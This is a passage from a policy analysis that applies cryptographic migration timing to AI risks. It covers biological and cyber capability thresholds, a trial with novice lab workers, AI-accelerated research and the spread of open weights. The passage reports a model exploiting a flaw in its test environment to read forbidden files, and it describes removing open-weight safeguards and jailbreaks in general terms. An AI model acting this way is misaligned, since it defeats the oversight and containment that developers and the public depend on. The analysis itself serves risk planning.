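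The choice of verification method could change the lead time by years. Suppose chip makers need three years to design and produce a chip with verification features, and data centres replace their chips over the following four. Inspectors would then need seven years to reach full coverage. If engineers could instead design a separate monitoring device in two years and install it on existing chips in one, full coverage would take three years. These figures are illustrative, though the SL5 draft supports the assumption that new chip features take years. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but they would miss violations known only to loyal staff.

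The political and technical work can run in parallel. If diplomats need five years to reach an agreement and engineers need five to build the means of checking compliance, starting both now takes five years, while waiting for the agreement before funding the engineers takes ten.

### The durations side by side

In the table, "observed" means the measure has taken effect, "scheduled" means a law or policy sets a future date, and "estimated" means the date is a forecast.

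| Measure | Starting event | In force | Time taken | Still missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Policy, September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months | Protection against states; proof against new jailbreaks | Observed |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Framework, December 2023 | July 2025 | 19 months | Proof against new jailbreaks | Observed |
| Option of SL5 for model weights | Task force founded, March 2025 | 2028 or 2029 | 3 to 5 years | Secure chips and buildings; some basic research | Estimated |
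| DNA screening for federally funded US buyers | Guidance, October 2010 | October 2027 | 17 years | NIST funding; older benchtop machines | Scheduled |
| DNA screening for all US buyers | Guidance, October 2010 | 2028 at the earliest | At least 18 years | An act of Congress | Estimated |
| Fixes for flaws already under attack | Release of the fix | Varies by operator | 55 days for half; over a year for about 8% | Fixes for old equipment | Observed |
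| Early access to Mythos for defenders | Announcement, April 2026 | April 2026 | Almost none | Faster repairs | Observed |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 years | Evidence of compliance | Scheduled |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | Independent audits | Observed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Evidence of compliance | Scheduled |
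| Illinois's audits | Law signed, July 2026 | 2028 | About 1½ years | Experience with such audits | Scheduled |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Talks agreed, November 2013 | Text due in late 2028 | 13 years so far; at least 15 | A text; a decision on legal force | 13 years observed, the rest estimated |
| Verification of AI agreements | Start of a full programme | No date | 3 to 7 years in the example | Tested technology; an agreement to verify | Illustrative |

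## How soon do dangerous capabilities arrive, and how well was this forecast?

A law takes effect on a known day, but people can disagree by years about when an AI capability arrived. In cryptography, the threat arrival time (z) ends when somebody can break the code. With AI, at least four events could end it:

- A model matches human experts on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions.
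- A developer announces that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that it can't rule this out.
- A controlled trial shows that a model gives people real help with a dangerous task.
- Somebody carries out an attack with a model's help.

Acting on benchmark results sometimes means preparing for a danger that is still years away, but waiting for an attack leaves no time to prepare. The benchmark results also don't always come before the attack.

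### Biological weapons

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored almost twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions, many with images, about laboratory problems. The experts average about 22%.

A month later, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines:

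- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and to use them.
- **CB-2:** the model can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

The table lists what developers announced.

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement |
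|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the threshold then in force |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | At OpenAI's threshold, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | No change in the level of protection |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past CB-1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
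| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | At CB-1 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 |

Several of these decisions were close. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each card, called keeping Opus 4.5 at its existing level a "non-trivial decision" (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*). The judgement on Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's card. Anthropic called its CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it reached the same result for Opus 5 in July.

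As with the first use of ASL-3, the dates show when Anthropic stopped being confident that its models were below a threshold, which could be well before the models crossed it.

The threshold also moved in May 2026, when Anthropic reworded CB-2. The old wording covered any model that could significantly help people develop new weapons, while the new wording requires the model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. The change probably mattered within weeks, because in June Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds close to the old wording. If Mythos 5 did meet the old definition, z for new weapons ended in June 2026 under that definition but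 had not ended by November under the new one.

Anthropic places its models below CB-2 because they still have poor scientific judgement. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it rarely produced new ideas, made errors of scale and gave overoptimistic plans until challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the mistakes, while others built on them. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists using the model from that of specialists using it.

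Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better in similar exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but doubts that such tests will give advance warning of a sudden jump. He also wants Anthropic to state what score would count as crossing the threshold.

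### A trial with 153 novices

Most of these tests grade written plans or computer analyses, but a person who wants to make a virus also has to work with living cells. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help with this laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no scientific instruction.

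The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and language models. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
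|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so a model that had outscored virologists on a benchmark and another that Anthropic had put under its strongest safeguards did not measurably help novices finish the work. For these models, z had ended according to the first two events in the list but not according to the trial.

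The models did seem to help a little. People who used them got further through most of the procedures and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people in either group finished. If the models had truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

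It also can't show how much a 2026 model would help. The 2025 models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a better model would make fewer of these mistakes. But participants had trouble with the physical work too, and better written advice may not help much there. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching. The participants were also beginners at getting good answers from a model, and a trained biologist might have gained more.

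On the other hand, the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. Success in the trial would not have proved that a novice could make a weapon alone. As of December 2026, no biological attack with AI help was publicly known.

### Cyberattacks

An AI-assisted cyberattack came before developers' main announcements about their models' hacking abilities. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations that September and had broken into a few. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. OpenAI first treated a model as reaching its high threshold for cyber capability in February 2026, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public that April.

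The order is different from that in biology because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, without a laboratory, and can retry within seconds if an attempt fails. A good score on a realistic hacking test is therefore much closer to a real attack than a good score on virology questions is to a weapon.

The 2025 attack was also less serious than the threats described in the later announcements. Skilled people directed the model, and the group succeeded against only a few targets. By 2026 developers were more worried about models that could find and exploit unknown flaws with little expert help. If z means the time until any successful attack with AI, it had ended by September 2025. If it means the time until people without expert skills can hack at an expert level, the developers' dates of February to April 2026 are a better guide.

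In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber abilities in the world, and the company limits access to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, and anyone can use it. September's Mythos 5.1 was at least as strong as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own cyber tests.

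A model can also cross security boundaries without a criminal directing it. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it still matters for z(frontier) because it happened without anyone releasing or stealing the model.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two used to.

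METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks (METR (2026)). Evidence on the overall pace was less clear. In an August report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of less than a factor of 2 for its models up to 15 July. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by that date, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the company had not.

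On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not reached the threshold. The next day it told investors in a filing that the company had reached it, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress. Mowshowitz disagreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2. Planners would date the threshold to November if they counted expected progress, as Anthropic did in the filing, but to some point in the future if they counted only what Anthropic says its released models have shown.

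The best outside estimate comes from an 11-week METR investigation, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The investigation found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

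Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that a factor of 2 implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Her calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose that in a normal year extra computing contributes one unit of progress and better methods contribute two. Doubling the total from three units to six, with the same growth in computing, requires five units from better methods, or 2.5 times as many. She puts the range at 2 to 3 times.
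2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. This brings her estimate to about 10 times.

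Anthropic staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times. If the speed-up keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The weakest part of the argument is the second step's equal weighting of labour and experiments. If experiments matter more, extra labour achieves less, and progress could slow when researchers run short of computing. METR found no obvious bottleneck of this kind for the next year, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear right answers.

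Faster research would also shorten every other z. A capability 24 months away at the old pace would arrive in 12 months at twice that pace. It would take 22 months with METR's lowest factor and 8 months with its highest.

### The length of tasks that models complete

METR's most widely used measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*).

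Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025. Extending that to December 2026 gives about 17 hours at the historical rate and 34 hours at the 2025 rate. Measured values have been higher than either rate predicts. In February 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours because it had few tasks that were long enough. By June METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with the tasks it had. In November METR staff reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

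The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so a forecast of when models will reach a given task length could be wrong by five to eight months from this error alone.

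Real work may differ much more from the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal research tasks. The tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than the METR-based estimates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take roughly two years at the 2025 rate and three at the historical one. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI also grew more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

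The time horizon also has limits as a predictor of danger. It measures software work, so it has some bearing on hacking and AI research but little on growing cells. Users also need different success rates. A company may not trust a model that fails half the time, while a criminal who can attack a thousand targets needs only a few successes. A long horizon may therefore overstate a model's usefulness to a business while understating the threat to a poorly defended hospital.

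### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, about half of them experts and half "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

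The same institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most did not expect it before 2030, but tests the institute ran with the benchmark's makers suggested that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasts of the trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, overestimated success with AI models about fivefold. Experts and superforecasters expected 27% of participants with models to complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the expected advantage from models did not appear.

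| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Capability came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% chance | July 2025 | Sooner |
| Matching a team of virologists on a test | 2030 or later | April 2025 | Sooner, by five years or more |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Probably sooner |
| Time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | Seemed possible | Between November 2025 and February 2026 | Later, by three to six months |
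| Novices completing laboratory tasks with models | 27% | 5.2% | Later, if at all |

The two rows on time horizons come from individual researchers. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). People who follow the field closely have also expected progress too soon. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that models might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but they did not.

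These are only a few cases, but they suggest that forecasters tend to predict test scores too late and effects in the physical world too early. A plan that treats a benchmark result as the start of the threat should therefore allow for that result to come years sooner than experts expect. If the threat requires laboratory work, the same experts may expect it too soon. Forecasts of the cost of breaking SHA-1 stayed within a factor of ten partly because everyone agreed on what a collision was, and AI forecasts often lack such a clear test.

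The same forecast can look too late or too early, depending on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecasters published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development by 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Naam calculates that the tasks AI completes in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those models can complete in research inside OpenAI and Google.

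### How far the capability has to spread

Researchers usually measure the diffusion lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model first matching it. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI found lags of 5 to 22 months across several benchmarks. In October 2025, it used an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average lag of about three months. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate for 2026 was about eight months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Developers of open-weight models can also train them to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is for other abilities.

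Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. An open-weight equivalent would arrive in July 2026 with the three-month lag, in December 2026 with the eight-month lag, and in February 2028 with Epoch's longest early figure.

Outsiders may not have to wait for an open-weight model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and Fable 5's underlying hacking abilities were slightly greater than Mythos Preview's. Anyone who could defeat Fable 5's safeguards therefore faced a lag of nine weeks. Since then Anthropic has released the restricted and public versions on the same day, including the latest pair in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)), so anyone who can defeat the public version's safeguards faces no lag after release. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 when it released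 that model.

Falling costs widen access further. Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper as researchers find methods that need less computing and as chips improve. For GPT-3's level, the cost fell roughly threefold a year. The cost of running a model matters more to someone who has already downloaded one, and this cost falls faster. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was dropping between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

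In a more recent example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on coding tests at about half the cost per task, 12 weeks after Fable 5 came out. If that pace continued for a year, the cost would fall about 20-fold. List prices don't reflect much of this change because they are set per unit of text, and a better model can finish the same task with less text. Fable 5.2's list price is only 20% lower than Fable 5's was.

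### Ranges for the threat arrival time

The ranges below are rough judgements from the evidence above, and no developer or forecaster has endorsed them. They count from December 2026. For z(wide), they add 3 to 12 months to the date when a frontier model first had the capability. This lag covers the recent estimates and leaves some room for abilities that spread more slowly than benchmark scores.

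| Capability | z(frontier) | z(wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological weapons, by developers' thresholds | 0 (reached between May 2025 and April 2026) | 0 to 4 months |
| Help with known biological weapons, by a laboratory trial | Unknown; mid-2025 models gave no clear help | Unknown |
| Help with new biological weapons (CB-2) | 2 months to several years | 5 months to several years |
| Expert hacking by people without expert skills | 0 (reached between February and April 2026) | 0 to 4 months |
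| AI doubling the pace of AI research | 0, by Anthropic's own judgement | Depends on access to chips |
| AI replacing a company's research staff | Under 1 year to several years | Depends on access to chips |

The lower limit for CB-2 assumes that Anthropic's next model could cross the threshold and that it will follow the last one by 10 to 12 weeks, as the previous two did. There is no upper limit because the models' poor scientific judgement has persisted through several releases. For AI research, the short estimate comes from Cotra's extrapolation and the long one from the gap Naam found between test tasks and real work. Stolen or downloaded weights matter less here because the research also needs many chips for experiments.

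Anthropic may have lengthened z(wide) for its own future models. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not apply to models already on sale or to other developers. It also leaves z(frontier) unchanged if Anthropic keeps training stronger models for its own use.

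## What in AI corresponds to the shelf life of a secret?

In cryptography, the shelf life (x) matters because new encryption does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* puts x at 25 to 50 years for health records and at more than seven years for financial audits. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on measuring cryptographic security, calculates the chance that a quantum computer will arrive while records are still sensitive. Given NIST's 2035 deadline, a three-year migration and the forecast the paper uses, that chance is about 18% for records with a five-year life and about 83% for records with a 30-year life.

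In AI, an exposure has a shelf life if somebody can still exploit it after the threat arrives and the planned safety measure does not cover it. Whether the measure covers it depends on the measure. If developers learn to train open-weight models that can't help anyone make a weapon, the models they released earlier don't change, so the measure leaves an exposure with its own x. If instead every DNA supplier screens its orders, the screening also stops a customer who got advice from an old model, so x is zero, and screening closes that route no matter when it starts.

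The table gives a rough x for five exposures when the measure changes only what people build, buy or publish afterwards.

| Exposure | Can its owner take it back? | Rough shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | No | Until better models are freely available |
| Stolen weights | No | Until open-weight models catch up |
| Published data on dangerous viruses | No | Possibly decades |
| Insecure equipment | Yes, by repairing, isolating or replacing it | 10 to 15 years, sometimes more |
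| Model on the developer's own servers | Yes, at once | Zero |

### Copies of a model

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out. Storing a copy of the weights also costs almost nothing, since a two-terabyte model fits on a single disk. By contrast, *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* estimates that harvesting even 1% of encrypted traffic for ten years would cost roughly $10 billion to $100 billion, which few attackers can afford.

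A downloaded copy of a model doesn't change on its own, but people can add tools to it or train it further. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such additions and expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have brought the same improvement. Most additions were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold increase, while further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For a model that cost $10 million to train, an addition costing under $100,000 could therefore match the effect of a $50 million training budget.

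These gains do not simply multiply, because different additions help with different tasks. The figures are also from 2023, and developers now make many of these additions before release, which leaves less for others to gain. More recently, in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an AI agent's score on a set of practice hacking problems by more than 40% with only eight GPU-hours of computing. The problems are much easier than a real attack, but almost any attacker could afford the computing.

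A test on release day can therefore understate what a model will eventually be able to do. Under the framework, developers should test what a well-resourced team could get out of the weights by modifying them, and should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. This helps, but testers can try only the additions they know about, and copies of the model will still exist when somebody invents better additions.

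Built-in safeguards often don't last as long as the abilities they are meant to block. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that techniques for making open-weight models resist misuse could be undone by training the models on fewer than 100 examples. Ordinary customisation can also weaken safeguards by accident. Once one person has removed them, anybody can download the altered copy. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

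Developers can instead remove hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported that this makes safeguards more resistant to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this result and concludes that the filtering may contribute little or nothing. Two versions of a model can give identical answers but respond differently to further training, because their internal numbers are arranged differently. By changing this arrangement, the researchers reproduced the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model with little effort. Even if filtering works, someone can supply the missing information when using the model. Until this dispute is settled, a cautious planner would assume that attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards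 soon after its release.

A thief also gets a permanent copy, but its value depends on what other models are available. Asked in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* whether newer models soon make stolen ones worthless, Nevo said that stealing a model could give an attacker years of advantage, and that a model able to help someone do something terrible stays dangerous however good its successors are. In an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that stolen weights are worth little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, except when the stolen model is unreleased and speeds up AI research.

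The two views are compatible. If open-weight models trail by eight months, someone who steals a model on the day it is finished has eight months with abilities that others cannot download. After that the stolen copy still works, but anyone can download a model with the same abilities, so preventing the theft would no longer deny them to anyone. For a decision about laboratory security, x is therefore about eight months.

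### Models that a developer can withdraw

A model running on the developer's own servers is the main case in which x is zero. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which withdrew Fable 5 and restored access about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Any criminal using the model lost access when it was withdrawn, along with everyone else.

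When x is zero, the timing rule reduces to whether the migration time (y) is greater than the threat arrival time (z). Suppose a company needs three months to build a filter, but its model will be able to help with a serious attack in two months. The filter will be one month late, and the company can avoid the danger by switching off the model, or the risky feature, for that month.

Some harms can continue after a developer withdraws a model. Taking the model offline doesn't delete a malicious program it has already written, and a customer may have used its answers to train another model. Someone may also have stolen the weights.

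### Data that later models can use

Published data on dangerous viruses resemble encrypted messages that an attacker has stored. Most people can do little harm with the data today, but a later AI model might make them much more useful. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can take such data back from the open web. Some developers leave virus data out of training, but other people can then train the finished model on whatever is still online.

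Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite early evidence that training data affect how well biological AI models do on virus-related tasks. Two models did worse on these tasks when their developers left out virus data, and one improved when researchers added some later. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of control for newly created data. The lowest level has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their programs on a secure computer system and take away only results that have been checked. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, also wants to manage access to the very large datasets scientists will generate in the coming years.

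Facts about a virus do not expire, so their shelf life, x, could be decades. If x were 30 years, controls that take two years to introduce would be too late for some data unless the dangerous models were at least 32 years away. The shelf life would be shorter if later models could learn the same things from harmless data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this is possible and say they would then have to revise their levels.

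### Equipment bought before the defences arrive

Software flaws can go unnoticed for decades. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that many of the flaws the model found were 10 or 20 years old, and one was 27. The IT Nerd (2026), in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*, quotes a security specialist on four flaws in software that controls scientific equipment such as particle accelerators. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, and an AI system found them in under four hours. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports similar problems in connected devices.

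Unlike the publisher of a dataset, an owner of insecure equipment can end the exposure, but this often takes years. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) says industrial equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office technology. Buyers who don't secure a system before installing it are unlikely to do so later.

Suppose factories buy controllers every year and use each one for 15 years (x). Secure designs take five years to reach new purchases (y), and capable attack tools arrive in three (z). Then x + y is 20 years, which is 17 more than z, so work on secure designs had to start at least 17 years ago for factories to retire every insecure controller before the tools arrive. If the work starts now, factories install the last insecure controller in year 5 and use it until year 20. Any controller they buy between years 3 and 5 is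 open to attack from its first day.

The table counts controller-years, where one controller-year is one insecure controller in use for one year after the attack tools arrive.

| Case | Last insecure controller retires | Exposure from purchases made after today |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Year 20 | 70,500 controller-years |
| Attack tools arrive three years later | Year 20 | 57,500 controller-years |
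| Secure designs arrive three years sooner | Year 17 | 26,000 controller-years |

Stopping insecure purchases sooner helps more than a better forecast, which changes these figures only if somebody acts on it. In this example, a new forecast shouldn't affect the decision to start now unless it puts the attack tools at least 20 years away. Factories that spend a year finding out whether z is three years or six will buy another 1,000 insecure controllers in the meantime.

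The table leaves out controllers that factories already own, which secure designs for new products don't protect. If factories bought these at the same rate, the old controllers add 72,000 controller-years to the original example. With them included, a three-year delay in the attack tools would reduce total exposure by the same amount as getting secure designs three years sooner, but buyers and manufacturers have far more control over the designs.

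Owners can shorten x for the old controllers by replacing them sooner. If they replaced every controller after 10 years instead of 15, the last insecure one would go out of service in year 15. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) recommends separating equipment that owners cannot patch from the rest of the network and watching the traffic that reaches it. US agencies and Britain's NCSC warn in a fact sheet that state-backed hackers already exploit internet-facing devices that manufacturers no longer support. A US directive requires civilian federal agencies to manage how long they keep such devices.

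### When the danger changes over time

One objection to using x for AI is that an exposure may have no clear end date. A downloaded model can become more dangerous as people improve it, then matter less as better models appear. A single number of years hides both changes.

Secrets have a milder version of this problem. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* treats data as fully sensitive for a fixed period and worthless afterwards. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (2020) also lets a secret's value stay constant or fall by a fixed proportion each year. Many secrets lose value gradually, but a fixed end date suits some, such as the script of a film that will soon be released.

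A planner can treat an AI exposure as a declining curve too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares releasing a model's weights with restricting access to them. In his model, what the release still adds to an actor's abilities after t years is:

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is what the release adds at first, and λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which the actor would otherwise get an equivalent model. Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is λ = 0.95, which means they would otherwise wait about a year on average. The release then adds 39% of q after one year and 6% after three. If a planner ignores anything below 10% of q, x is about 2.4 years. For opportunistic criminals with almost no other way to get such a model, λ is close to zero and x is much longer. The formula helps define x, but these rates are assumptions, so it doesn't make x easier to measure.

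The curve also doesn't have to decline at first. If additions double the model's usefulness during the first year and λ is 0.2, the advantage rises to 164% of its original level. For a sophisticated attacker, the same doubling leaves only 77% after a year, because equivalent models are arriving quickly.

Even when the curve falls, the total danger may not, because the formula measures only the danger that one release adds. An old model may add little because attackers can download a newer one that is at least as dangerous. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. Restricting later releases would slow this accumulation, but the last models released before the restriction would stay useful to attackers for longer.

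## How can the two times be compared when both are uncertain?

The timing rule requires a single number for each duration. A planner who uses a forecaster's median date as the deadline accepts a 50% chance of being late. The planner can do better by estimating the chance of being late and how much harm that would cause.

### What a median hides

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives 2030 as his median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His full forecast, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives a 10% chance that such AI arrives within about a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five.

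Ord's median date for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

A median can fall on an unlikely date. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) combines two kinds of forecast for when a quantum computer will be able to break today's public-key codes. Surveys of experts centred on 2038 to 2040, and a model of hardware progress centred on about 2052. The combined forecast has two peaks, and its median, about 2046, lies in the dip between them. The paper therefore uses the chance of arrival by each date: about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

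If the finishing date is certain, a planner can read the chance of being late directly from these figures. An organisation that will complete its migration at the end of 2035 has about a one-in-six chance of being late. This estimate is only as reliable as the forecast, and giving the surveys less or more weight moves it between 8% and 24%.

### The chance of being late

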